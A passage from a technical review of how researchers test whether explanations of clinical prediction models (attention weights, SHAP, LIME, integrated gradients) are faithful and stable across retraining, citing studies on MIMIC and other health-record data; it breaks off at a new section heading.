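Case studies like those for RETAIN and DT-BEHRT can show that an explanation is plausible. To test whether it is faithful, researchers alter the record or the attention weights, run the model again and check whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies. Most of the early evidence comes from models that read text, and a broad comparison on coded records followed in 2026.

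### Two scores and a search

If the highlighted codes drive the prediction, comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the prediction when those codes are removed, should be high. Sufficiency, the drop when only those codes are kept, should be low. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined both scores in research on text, using the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Fan and colleagues describe sufficiency as the drop after removing the features marked as unimportant in an explanation, which is the same calculation because only the important features remain.

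Most methods score every code, so the result depends on how many of the top-scoring codes count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore average over five cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%). PyHealth, the open-source library behind Fan and colleagues' benchmark, uses the same five by default.

Suppose a patient has ten codes and a predicted risk of 0.70, and we use three cut-offs.

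| Codes counted as important | Risk without them | Risk with only them |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Top 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Top 5 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

The drops in the middle column are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, so comprehensiveness, their average, is 0.25. The drops in the last column are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.06, so sufficiency is 0.22. Both scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, so DeYoung and colleagues also score random rankings. If deleting random codes also lowered the risk by 0.25 on average, the model's ranking would be no better than a random one.

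They compared attention weights with gradients and LIME as ways of scoring words in seven text datasets. Gradients measure how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word's embedding. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for many altered copies of the input. Attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three on every dataset. In a fact-checking task, it scored 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random rankings and 0.212 for LIME. Yet on five of the seven datasets, attention agreed best with the passages that people had marked as evidence. An explanation that is plausible but not faithful would produce this pattern.

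Another kind of test keeps the input fixed and searches for different attention weights that give the same output. Suppose a patient has three visits, whose hidden states would produce scores of 2, 1 and 0 if each received all the attention. The model's score is the average of these, weighted by attention. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a score of 1, but so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. A chart of the first set of weights would highlight the first and third visits, while a chart of the second would highlight only the second visit.

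### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran this search on recurrent networks that process text in both directions and apply attention to the hidden states. Their tasks ranged from classifying film reviews to answering questions. The two medical tasks were to predict from a MIMIC-III discharge summary whether the patient had a diabetes code and to distinguish chronic from acute anaemia.

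They first compared how attention ranks words with two other rankings, one based on gradients and the other on how much the prediction changes when each word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In the medical tasks, τ averaged between 0.38 and 0.47. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that two rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

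Jain and Wallace then replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately. The correlation between attention and gradients rose to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. Much of the earlier mismatch therefore seems to come from the recurrent network, which mixes information across words before attention weighs them, as Dipole does across visits.

They searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but the output was still 0.01 with weights that emphasised "was". They found such alternatives for many inputs in every dataset. The main exception was patients whom the network classified as diabetic. For them, even shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words in the summary are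 enough to indicate diabetes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained network would produce them. A text of 179 words, the average for the film reviews, has 179 weights but only one output, so we should expect other weights to produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

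They proposed stricter tests. The simplest test sets all the attention weights to the same value and retrains the network. If the network predicts equally well, the task doesn't need attention, and the attention weights aren't worth interpreting. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, hardly changed. On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did contribute there. They also compared networks trained from different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary when no one is trying to change them.

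Next, they trained a complete second network to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. This is harder than choosing attention weights separately for each text, because one set of parameters has to work for every patient, but they succeeded. For diabetes, the second network had the same F1 score as the original, 0.775, but clearly different attention. The distance between the two attention patterns averaged 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69.

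Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the rival's attention was as good as the original's by giving both to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They fixed this network's weights in advance and measured its F1 score.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 |
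| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
| From the rival network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |

The original attention was much more useful than the rival's for diabetes and film reviews, but no better for anaemia. The diabetes result is less clear because the rival in this test was more extreme than the one that matched the original, and its F1 score had already fallen to 0.690. The comparison is therefore partly between a good network and a worse one. The film-review rival still scored 0.905 on its own task, so that result doesn't have this problem.

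Even a clear win in this test doesn't establish faithfulness, because it shows only that the original attention picks out words that help a different network. A faithful explanation has to identify the words that the original network relied on. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the rival attention patterns should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious, and that attention may still be useful to people who only want a plausible one.

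*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a method that trains a network to give little attention to chosen words while still depending on them. A hospital's model trained this way could in principle use a patient's ethnicity without a chart of its attention showing it.

### Clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on medical predictions, using doctors' and nurses' notes as input instead of codes. They used MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and 25 conditions common in intensive-care patients. For two more tasks, they used records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications after hip or knee surgery.

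In most cases, the researchers could change the attention weights greatly with almost no change in the prediction. For one patient, the original weights gave a prediction of 0.694 and a very different set gave 0.699. Average correlations between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the recurrent network, and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the simple layer that processes each word separately.

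They also replaced the attention weights with weights from a logistic regression on word counts, so words with large coefficients received more attention. When they made this swap after training, the AUC for death within a year fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and the AUC for knee complications rose from 0.79 to 0.81. The drop was larger for the 25 conditions, from 0.86 to 0.81. The network therefore works almost as well on several tasks when another model sets its attention weights.

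Attention still improved the recurrent network's predictions. Without it, the network's AUC for death within a year was only 0.74, and the gap was similar on the other tasks. But logistic regression alone reached 0.82 and stayed within about one point of the attention model on all five tasks. A hospital that wanted an explanation could have used the regression's coefficients with almost no loss of accuracy.

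These results may not hold for coded records. The notes averaged roughly 2,600 to 3,900 words per patient, which leaves a lot of room to rearrange the weights without changing the prediction. When a patient has only two visits, and their hidden states would give different scores, only one pair of weights produces a given average. A transformer that reads hundreds of codes is much closer to the case of the notes. RETAIN applies its weights to the visits' own embeddings, so it avoids the mixing that lowered the correlations, but deleting a code still changes its attention weights.

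### A study that favoured attention

Feng, Hanna and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks*. They used 614 intensive-care stays of patients with a haemorrhagic stroke (a bleed in or around the brain). Their transformer used data from the first 24 hours to predict death over the following six days. The inputs were seven hourly vital signs and 196 other features, mainly laboratory values, so this study did not test lists of codes either.

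Feng and colleagues compared attention with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features. To test each method, they replaced the features it ranked most important with random values and measured the fall in AUC. They then did the same with the features it ranked least important, which should barely change the AUC.

| Model | Explanation | AUC change, most important features | AUC change, least important features |
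|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Size of coefficients | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Recurrent network | SHAP | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| Transformer | Attention | −0.36 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | SHAP | −0.40 | −0.01 |

Feng and colleagues write that attention surpassed SHAP, but they compare the transformer's attention with SHAP scores for the logistic regression and the recurrent network. The transformer's larger fall may only mean that it is more sensitive to random values. To compare two explanation methods, we have to apply both to the same model. In the last two rows, where both were applied to the same model, losing the features SHAP picked hurt predictions more than losing those attention picked.

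Attention was better than SHAP at identifying the least important features. Replacing the features that attention chose as least important lowered the transformer's predicted probability by almost nothing, while replacing SHAP's choices lowered it by 0.07. The results of the fair comparison are therefore mixed, and its differences in AUC are small for 614 patients, given that the transformer's AUC had a standard deviation of nearly 0.03 in cross-validation.

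### Does the explanation get the direction right?

Attention weights are always positive, so they don't show whether a code raised or lowered the predicted risk. A drug that lowers the predicted risk can receive the largest weight in the record, and a doctor who sees it highlighted will usually assume that it raised the risk.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often explanations show the wrong direction for a feature's effect. They remove the feature with the largest score, ignoring its sign. If the score was positive, removal should make the model less confident in its prediction, so a rise in confidence means the direction was wrong. They tested this on text and images, not medical records.

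They tested raw attention and a version that multiplies each weight by its gradient. The gradient measures how much the prediction would change if that weight rose slightly. Suppose one code has a weight of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of −0.5. The products are 0.008 and −0.1. The second code counts for more despite its smaller weight, and the minus sign shows that it lowers the prediction.

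| Score | Restaurant and business reviews | News | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 31% wrong | 28% wrong | 40% wrong |
| Attention × gradient | 2% wrong | 3% wrong | 6% wrong |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% wrong | 18% wrong | 27% wrong |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% wrong | 7% wrong | 25% wrong |

The score in the last row is also always positive, yet it has far fewer errors than attention alone. The gradient therefore helps both by supplying the sign and by moving features that matter more to the top of the list. Adding layers to a network generally increased the errors, which is a concern for transformers.

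Explanations with the wrong direction scored about as well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency as those with the right one, probably because both measures remove many features at once, so one mistake about the top-ranked feature has little effect on the average. RETAIN's contributions have a sign, but they could also get the direction wrong, since deleting a code with a positive contribution can shift the attention and raise the predicted risk.

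### Six methods on coded records

Fan and colleagues ran their benchmark on MIMIC-IV, a newer database from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. The models used ICD codes, laboratory results and the time between them to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. For each task, they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer, which gave nine pairings of model and task. They tested each pairing on about 1,000 random samples, with a random ranking as a baseline.

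SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a model gives a risk of 0.10 without an ultrasound or furosemide, 0.50 with either one and 0.60 with both. Deleting the ultrasound alone lowers the risk by only 0.10, because the furosemide carries much of the same information. SHAP instead averages the ultrasound's effect over both orders in which the codes could be added to the record. The ultrasound adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its score is 0.25. The furosemide also scores 0.25, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 0.50. A record with 30 codes has more than a billion possible subsets, so the version that Fan and colleagues used, Kernel SHAP, estimates the scores from a sample of them.

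LIME also deletes random sets of features, here creating 200 altered records per patient, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear regression to the predictions, giving more weight to records closer to the original, and uses the coefficients as the features' scores. Both methods use only the model's inputs and outputs.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, often all zeros, and moves to the patient's real input in small steps, 50 in this benchmark. It averages each feature's gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the feature's total change from the baseline. The scores add up to the difference between the model's predictions for the baseline and for the patient. The steps matter because the gradient at the patient's real input alone can mislead. If a patient's risk is already 0.99, a small change to any one code hardly moves it, even if the codes together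 raised it from 0.10.

DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, but it passes the differences back through the layers in a single sweep. This is faster, but it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Attention can also hide a feature's influence, because when one weight falls, softmax raises the others, and they may compensate. GIM, a 2025 method designed for language models, adjusts the gradients to account for this.

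Gradient-weighted attention multiplies attention by gradient and combines the products across the network. It requires a model with attention, so Fan and colleagues could test it in only six of the nine pairings. They ranked the methods by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). For the ten-code patient, this score would be 0.25 × 0.78, or about 0.20.

| Method | Beat random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
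|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than a random ranking in three of nine pairings, which is a strong reason to test either method on the model in question before relying on it. All three of DeepLIFT's poor results involved models with attention. Integrated gradients was the most consistent of the methods that work on all three models.

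Gradient-weighted attention's lead over integrated gradients is much less certain. If the two were equally good, gradient-weighted attention would still win at least four of the six pairings by chance about a third of the time. The six pairings also come from only two models on the same three tasks, and counting wins leaves out how large each win was.

Some of the models predicted poorly. On length of stay, the transformer chose the right category for 24% of patients, compared with 59% for StageNet. Gradient-weighted attention performed unusually badly in only one pairing, which Fan and colleagues attribute to this weak training. They may be right, but a faithful method should be able to explain a bad model too, and a hospital checking a model for faults would need it to.

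For ketoacidosis, the transformer was right for 99.7% of patients but had an F1 score of only 0.09. These figures imply that fewer than four patients in 1,000 had the condition. With a random sample of patients, the removal test is therefore almost entirely about why the models gave a low risk, but doctors would mostly want to know why a patient's risk was high.

Fan and colleagues conclude that attention, "when leveraged properly", is an efficient and faithful way to interpret these models. The six methods they tested did not include raw attention weights, so the benchmark doesn't contradict Jain and Wallace or support the attention charts that accompany many health-record models. Adding the raw weights would have taken little extra work, since the models already compute them.

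The benchmark also measured running time. Explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Based on the reported speed-ups, integrated gradients would take a little over 40 hours and gradient-weighted attention about three. Fan and colleagues therefore call SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for this kind of data. This is a serious objection for a study of a whole hospital population, but not for a doctor with one patient, since SHAP would take about eight seconds per patient on average.

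They suggest adding an attention layer to recurrent models so that the faster method can be used. In their tests, this lowered StageNet's AUC slightly, from 0.958 to 0.944 for death and from 0.860 to 0.845 for ketoacidosis.

### What deletion does to a record

All these scores depend on the model responding meaningfully to a shortened record. But a record with codes deleted may be unlike any real patient's, and training does not ensure that a model's predictions are sensible on such input. If we delete the code for heart failure but leave a six-day admission, the breathing support and the diuretic, the predicted risk may fall because the model has lost an important code, or it may change simply because that combination never appeared in the training data.

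Removal tests can create odd records, as PyHealth's current implementation shows. It deletes a medical code by replacing it with padding, the filler that normally marks an empty position. In the format that StageNet uses, the times stay in place, so a visit can keep its date but lose all its codes. PyHealth sets numerical features to zero by default. A potassium level of zero is incompatible with life, though zero would mean an average value if the numbers had been standardised first. If a test would delete every code, PyHealth keeps the first one because some models can't process an empty record.

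Sufficiency tests produce the least realistic records. At the 1% cut-off, a patient with several long admissions may be left with a single diagnosis. A random baseline only partly corrects for this. Random deletions also produce unrealistic records, but deleting a heart-failure code while leaving its treatment may distort a model's prediction more than deleting an old flu vaccination.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a model can exploit this weakness. The method adds a detector for inputs with words removed and changes the model's confidence only on those inputs. On a dataset of medical trial reports, comprehensiveness for attention rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the F1 score on complete texts stayed at 58.2. Random explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.65, well above attention's original 0.13. Fan and colleagues had no reason to cheat in this way, but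 the result matters for their benchmark because it shows that the scores can depend heavily on how a model treats incomplete inputs that it would never receive in use.

One remedy is to use several removal methods and average the results. Liu and colleagues deleted words, replaced them with a neutral mask, or set their attention to zero. Averaging makes a finding less dependent on one kind of artificial input, but all three kinds are still artificial.

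A more thorough remedy is to delete the highlighted features from the training data as well and train a new model on the incomplete records. DeYoung and colleagues mention this alternative but reuse the existing model. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests whether the features are replaceable, not whether the original model used them. If we remove every ultrasound, the new model may learn to rely on furosemide and predict just as well, even if the original model relied on the ultrasound.

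In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) trained simple linear models to imitate a neural network that assigns 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge summaries. This method doesn't require deleting any inputs. They object that LIME learns from altered inputs that don't exist in the data, and they cite earlier work in which this weakness was used to produce harmless-looking explanations for a racially biased model. On new summaries, the linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.79 with the network's, compared with −0.20 for a similar regression trained on the true codes.

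Every input in that test is a real document, and a doctor can check whether the two models agree on a particular patient before trusting the explanation. But agreement is only partial evidence for the explanation, because two models can reach the same answer from different words, especially when several words in a summary refer to the same disease.

Researchers could also choose deletions that leave a believable patient. In the invented record from the first section, a suspicion of heart failure led to both the ultrasound and the furosemide. If we delete only the ultrasound, the record still shows a diuretic but not the related investigation. If we delete both, along with the code for breathlessness, what remains looks like the record of a woman with diabetes and high blood pressure at a routine check-up. The training data probably contain thousands of similar visits, so the model's new estimate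 would be much easier to interpret. Grouping codes this way takes medical knowledge, which a test that removes the top 10% doesn't use.

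## Retraining tests: does the explanation survive a new random seed?

A removal test examines one trained model. Training the network again on the same records with a different random seed would produce a slightly different model, which might highlight other codes for the same patient. In a retraining test, researchers train the same network many times, changing only the random seed, and measure how much the explanations for each patient differ.

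Like the starting weights, the order in which the network processes small batches of patients is random. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step to keep it from memorising the data. Fixing the random seed controls all of this, but Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) point out in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* that parallel computations can also finish in a different order each time, which can change the result.

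### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose a small heart-failure model has only two inputs: u is 1 if the record contains an ultrasound of the heart, and f is 1 if it contains furosemide. The model computes

z = 4(α_u u + α_f f) − 2

and converts z to a risk with the logistic function. The attention weights α_u and α_f add up to 1 and, to keep the example simple, are the same for every patient. One training run ends with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another with 0.1 and 0.9.

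| Record contains | Risk, run A (0.9 on ultrasound) | Risk, run B (0.9 on furosemide) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ultrasound only | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Furosemide only | 0.17 | 0.83 |

If doctors who suspect heart failure always order both the ultrasound and furosemide, every record contains both codes or neither. Runs A and B then have the same AUC, and training doesn't favor either. But for a patient with both codes, run A's attention chart highlights the ultrasound and run B's highlights the furosemide.

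Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, define the competitive set as every model f of a given kind whose test error satisfies L(f) ≤ L_min + ε, where L_min is the lowest error any model of that kind achieves and ε is a small tolerance. When a network has more parameters than there are patients, the set can be very large, and which member training produces depends partly on chance. Miller and Blume warn that an explanation may therefore reflect an arbitrary draw from the set.

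### How much do explanations change?

Yadav and Subbian (2025) ran this test in *When Attention Fails* with 1,000 variants of a recurrent network with attention, each trained from different random starting weights on clinical time series with many features. The networks predicted death and sorted patients into severity groups. The attention weights in such a model apply to individual features at specific times, such as the heart rate in the fifth hour.

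Attention scores for the same patient differed significantly across the variants. Yadav and Subbian inspected the distributions of the weights and found that the networks did not consistently give high weight to the same pairs. They conclude that attention is unreliable for interpreting clinical decisions based on this kind of data.

Some disagreement about exact pairs is harmless. Heart rates in neighbouring hours are usually similar, so if one run put the most attention on the fifth hour and another on the sixth, a doctor would read both charts the same way. Adding up the attention on closely related inputs before comparing the runs would separate these differences from cases in which one run puts the most attention on heart measurements and another on kidney measurements.

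The problem was already visible in text models. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, reused Jain and Wallace's code and trained each network with ten seeds. One task was to find diabetes in MIMIC discharge summaries. They took the 20% of words with the most attention in each run and compared the lists using the Jaccard distance,

J = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

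which is the share of all the listed words that appear on only one list. Two lists of ten words with five in common contain 15 different words, so the distance is 10/15, or 67%.

Madhyastha and Jain report that, on average, 40–60% of the most important items differed between seeds. If these are Jaccard distances, two lists of ten words would still share about six or seven. Attention was especially unstable on the diabetes task, even though Jain and Wallace had found that shuffling the attention weights considerably changed the predictions for diabetic patients. Attention can therefore strongly affect each network's predictions and still differ between networks.

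Gradient-based explanations shifted in much the same way. So did explanations from LIME, which Madhyastha and Jain tested on news and film reviews, though LIME's own random sampling may account for part of its variation.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, studied SHAP explanations of networks trained on structured medical data. For each of six tasks, they trained ten networks with different seeds and ten with the training data in different orders. They trained a classifier to tell which of two networks had produced an explanation. Separability is 2|M − 0.5|, where M is the classifier's score. It is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right.

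Their consistency score rises as explanations become harder to tell apart. It was 0.586 for predicting raised blood sugar from Saudi hospital records, but only 0.024 for predicting death in MIMIC-IV, the lowest of the six. Charts with a low score may still look alike to a doctor. If one network's SHAP scores were always 2% larger than another's, a classifier might learn to tell them apart even though both networks highlighted the same features in the same order.

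### Patients' risks change too

In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) trained 200 recurrent networks on MIMIC-III that differed only in their random seed. The networks' average AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.862, with a standard deviation of just 0.003. Yet for some patients, the predicted risk differed between networks by up to 57.5 percentage points. That is an extreme case among many patients and 200 networks, so a comparison of ten networks would usually give a narrower range.

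These differences can change decisions. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own alarm threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths. They show one patient for whom the networks' alarm decisions agreed and another for whom the decisions were sharply split.

Lopez-Martinez and colleagues found milder changes in models trained on data closer to the coded histories discussed so far. They trained an ordinary feed-forward network ten times to predict emergency admissions in the next 30 days, using diagnosis, procedure and drug codes, along with other data, from the records of 1.6 million Stanford patients. Kendall's τ between the patient rankings of two runs averaged 0.931, so about 97% of patient pairs stayed in the same order. For admissions due to diabetes, which were extremely rare, τ was only 0.588, so about 79% of pairs kept their order.

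Even small changes between runs matter when a clinic can help only a few people. Among the 30 patients with the highest predicted risk of an emergency admission each month, the share of each sex varied by about ten percentage points across runs.

Neither study compared explanations, but a change in a patient's predicted risk can also change the explanation. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the predicted risk and a baseline. If two runs share a baseline but predict risks of 0.20 and 0.60 for the same patient, their SHAP totals must differ by 0.40, so at least one feature must receive a different score, however faithful the method is.

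Retraining with a new seed also tests only part of the uncertainty. Miller and Blume simulated patients with five characteristics and fitted each model 100 times, using 500 patients for training. For each patient, they measured the range containing the middle 95% of predicted risks. These are the average ranges for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%.

| Model | New seed, same patients | New training patients |
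|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, standard fitting | 0 points | 26 points |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 14 points | 49 points |

Miller and Blume describe the effect of the seed as comparable to that of new training data, but here it is less than a third as large. The logistic regression gives the same result with every seed because its fitting procedure involves no randomness, yet its predictions would still change considerably if the hospital had treated 500 other people. An explanation that stays the same under a new seed may therefore still change with a new sample of patients.

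The networks were also less stable than logistic regression on real data on deaths after a heart attack. Much of the variation affected patients far above the 7% risk threshold for treatment decisions, so it often did not change the decision.

### Is the explanation wrong, or is the model different?

An explanation that changes between seeds can still be faithful, because two models can rely on different codes, as the toy models do. Deleting the ultrasound lowers the risk predicted by run A from 0.88 to 0.17, but lowers run B's prediction only to 0.83, so a method that produced the same chart for both models would be wrong about at least one of them.

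Watson and colleagues provide evidence that this happens in practice. They measured each explanation's infidelity, which is high if the scores poorly predict how the output responds to changes in the input. Infidelity was low for every network, even though the explanations differed between networks. This suggests that the SHAP scores differed because the networks had learned different things, although the measure relies on altered inputs and so shares some of the weaknesses of removal tests. SHAP also depends only on a model's inputs and outputs, so apart from sampling error it can't give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

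Attention can differ between two models that make the same predictions, as the trade-off between α and β in RETAIN showed. A difference in attention may therefore reflect a difference in the models' behaviour or only in how they represent the same calculation.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by running both models on the same altered records. If the models respond differently, as runs A and B do when the ultrasound is missing, their explanations should differ. If they respond identically but their attention charts highlight different codes, at least one chart is misleading.

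The differences that Yadav and Subbian found are therefore strong evidence that attention is a poor guide to what matters in a patient's illness, but weaker evidence that it is a poor guide to what each network relies on. Their result is also compatible with the good faithfulness scores that Fan and colleagues report for gradient-weighted attention, since faithfulness concerns one trained model at a time.

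### Averaging weights during training

Madhyastha and Jain tried to make separate runs end up closer together. Their method updates a running average of the network's weights after every batch. After each pass through the data, it replaces the current weights with the average and continues training. This dampens the effect of any single batch. A second version updates the average only when the weights have just moved more than usual.

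On the diabetes task, the standard deviation of a convolutional network's accuracy across seeds fell from 2.26 to 0.25 percentage points. Its average accuracy also fell, from 87.4% to 85.9%, a noticeable loss given that always guessing the more common answer would already be about 80% accurate. A recurrent network's average accuracy stayed at 87.7%, and the standard deviation of its accuracy fell from 1.44 to 0.60 points.

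The paper's headline figure, a 72% improvement in stability, refers to this variation in accuracy, not to the explanations. The explanations also became more alike. In one comparison, the average difference between attention patterns, measured by relative entropy, fell by about 60%.

### Training networks to agree

Watson and colleagues made agreement part of the training objective. They train ten networks together, along with a discriminator that tries to guess which network produced a given SHAP explanation. The ten networks minimise

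Σ [prediction error of network i − β × discriminator's error on network i's explanations],

with β set to 0.1. Each network therefore gains by predicting well and by giving explanations that the discriminator can't recognise. The final prediction is the average of all ten.

They also tested a much simpler method, averaging the last ten checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). These are some of the consistency scores.

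| Training method | Death, MIMIC-IV | Raised blood sugar, Saudi records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.024 | 0.586 |
| Ordinary, checkpoints averaged | 0.153 | 0.753 |
| Consistency training | 0.101 | 0.937 |
| Consistency training, checkpoints averaged | 0.295 | 0.018 |
| Consistency training, checkpoints and then the ten networks averaged | 0.178 | 0.892 |

Consistency training raised the score on all six tasks. On MIMIC-IV the score rose fourfold, but only to 0.101, which is still low. A second measure, based on the statistical distance between the explanations, rose only from 0.155 to 0.179.

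Watson and colleagues write that checkpoint averaging did not help, but in their results it improved ordinary networks on four of the six tasks, including both in the table. On MIMIC-IV it beat consistency training. Combining the two methods gave the best score for one task but nearly eliminated consistency on the other, so neither method is dependable.

Consistency training also lowered accuracy on the blood-sugar task from 83% to 72%, which Watson and colleagues call a slight decrease. They note that networks could satisfy the discriminator by giving every feature the same importance, but would then have to make the same prediction for every patient. More generally, a network can make its explanations match those of other networks by ignoring useful information that the others don't use.

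### Showing the uncertainty

Another approach is to show users how uncertain an explanation is. *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) modifies RETAIN to draw each attention score from a normal distribution. The network computes its mean and standard deviation from the patient's record. A large standard deviation means the feature's attention score is uncertain.

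In one reported case, an intensive-care patient had just gone onto a ventilator and their consciousness score had dropped from 15 to 10. The model emphasised both facts with little uncertainty. It also gave weight to a slightly low heart rate, but that weight had a wide spread.

The model's AUC for predicting death was 0.783, compared with 0.765 for RETAIN, and its predicted probabilities were closer to the observed rates. Heo and colleagues also asked clinicians to mark the meaningful variables in a few records. The model identified 87% of them, compared with 75% for RETAIN, and correctly excluded 82% of the others, compared with 68% for RETAIN.

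This is evidence of plausibility. Heo and colleagues did not check whether the attention stayed the same across seeds, and their model's spread comes from a single training run. In the toy example, run A could have a narrow spread around its weight of 0.9 on the ultrasound, and run B could have an equally narrow spread around its weight on the furosemide.

The same limitation could affect newer methods. *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) proposes attributions with uncertainty estimates, so that users can focus on feature-time pairs with high scores and low uncertainty. These estimates would protect users against a lucky or unlucky seed only if they included the differences between retrained models. Older methods are not an easy replacement for attention either. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025)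 reports that methods based on gradients, or on hiding or shuffling inputs, often perform poorly when the outcome to predict changes over time.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues compared ten ensembles of ten networks each. For emergency admissions, τ between patient rankings rose from 0.931 for single networks to 0.980 for ensembles, above the 0.965 for logistic regression, while the AUC stayed at 0.911.

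They did not compare explanations, but the toy models show why an ensemble should help. If we average runs A and B, a patient with both codes still has a risk of 0.88, and deleting either code lowers it to 0.50, so an explanation of the ensemble would give the ultrasound and the furosemide equal credit. A second ensemble of many runs would probably contain a similar mix of models and give a similar explanation.

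With an ensemble, the hospital has to train, store and run every network. Dusenberry and colleagues need only one recurrent network to estimate the uncertainty in the risk. Its embeddings are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers, and a new set of embeddings is drawn for each prediction. With 200 draws, its AUC on MIMIC-III was 0.861, compared with 0.864 for an ensemble of 200 networks, and the two gave similar ranges of risk for the four patients shown. Researchers could explain the prediction from each draw separately, but this would capture only the uncertainty that the embeddings represent.

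### What one explanation is worth to a clinician

A clinician usually sees one explanation from one trained model. Suppose the hospital has installed run A, and a cardiologist sees that the ultrasound accounts for almost all of a patient's estimated risk of 0.88. If the explanation is faithful, it helps the cardiologist check that estimate. If the ultrasound turned out to be normal, the cardiologist has good reason to distrust the estimate, because the model's input includes only the order for the test, not its result.

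Run B would have shown the opposite, so the cardiologist shouldn't conclude that the furosemide matters less. This disagreement between runs isn't visible in the chart or the model's AUC. If the hospital retrains the model next year and gets run B, the highlighted code will change for the same record, and doctors who have learned to check the ultrasound first will be checking the wrong thing.

A hospital could reduce this risk by training ten models and showing how many of them rank each code among the most important. If diabetes appears in all ten lists but the ultrasound and furosemide appear in five each, the doctor can see which part of the explanation depends on the random seed. The display could also group the ultrasound and furosemide, since a model can use either in place of the other. But retraining can't correct a fault in the data that all ten models share. If the records contain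 a palliative-care code entered shortly before death, all ten models will probably rank it among the most important.

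## Looking inside newer models for medical concepts

Most of the explanations discussed so far score a patient's codes or visits for a single prediction. This suits a model that predicts only heart failure or readmission. Newer transformers learn from whole coded histories and can estimate the risk of hundreds of diseases, so explaining them this way would require a separate list of codes for each disease in each patient. A ranking of single inputs may also fail to reveal a clinical state such as an infection, which affects many inputs at once (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, 2020). Researchers have therefore begun to ask which medical concepts a model has learned and whether its predictions depend on them.

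### Two transformers and their published explanations

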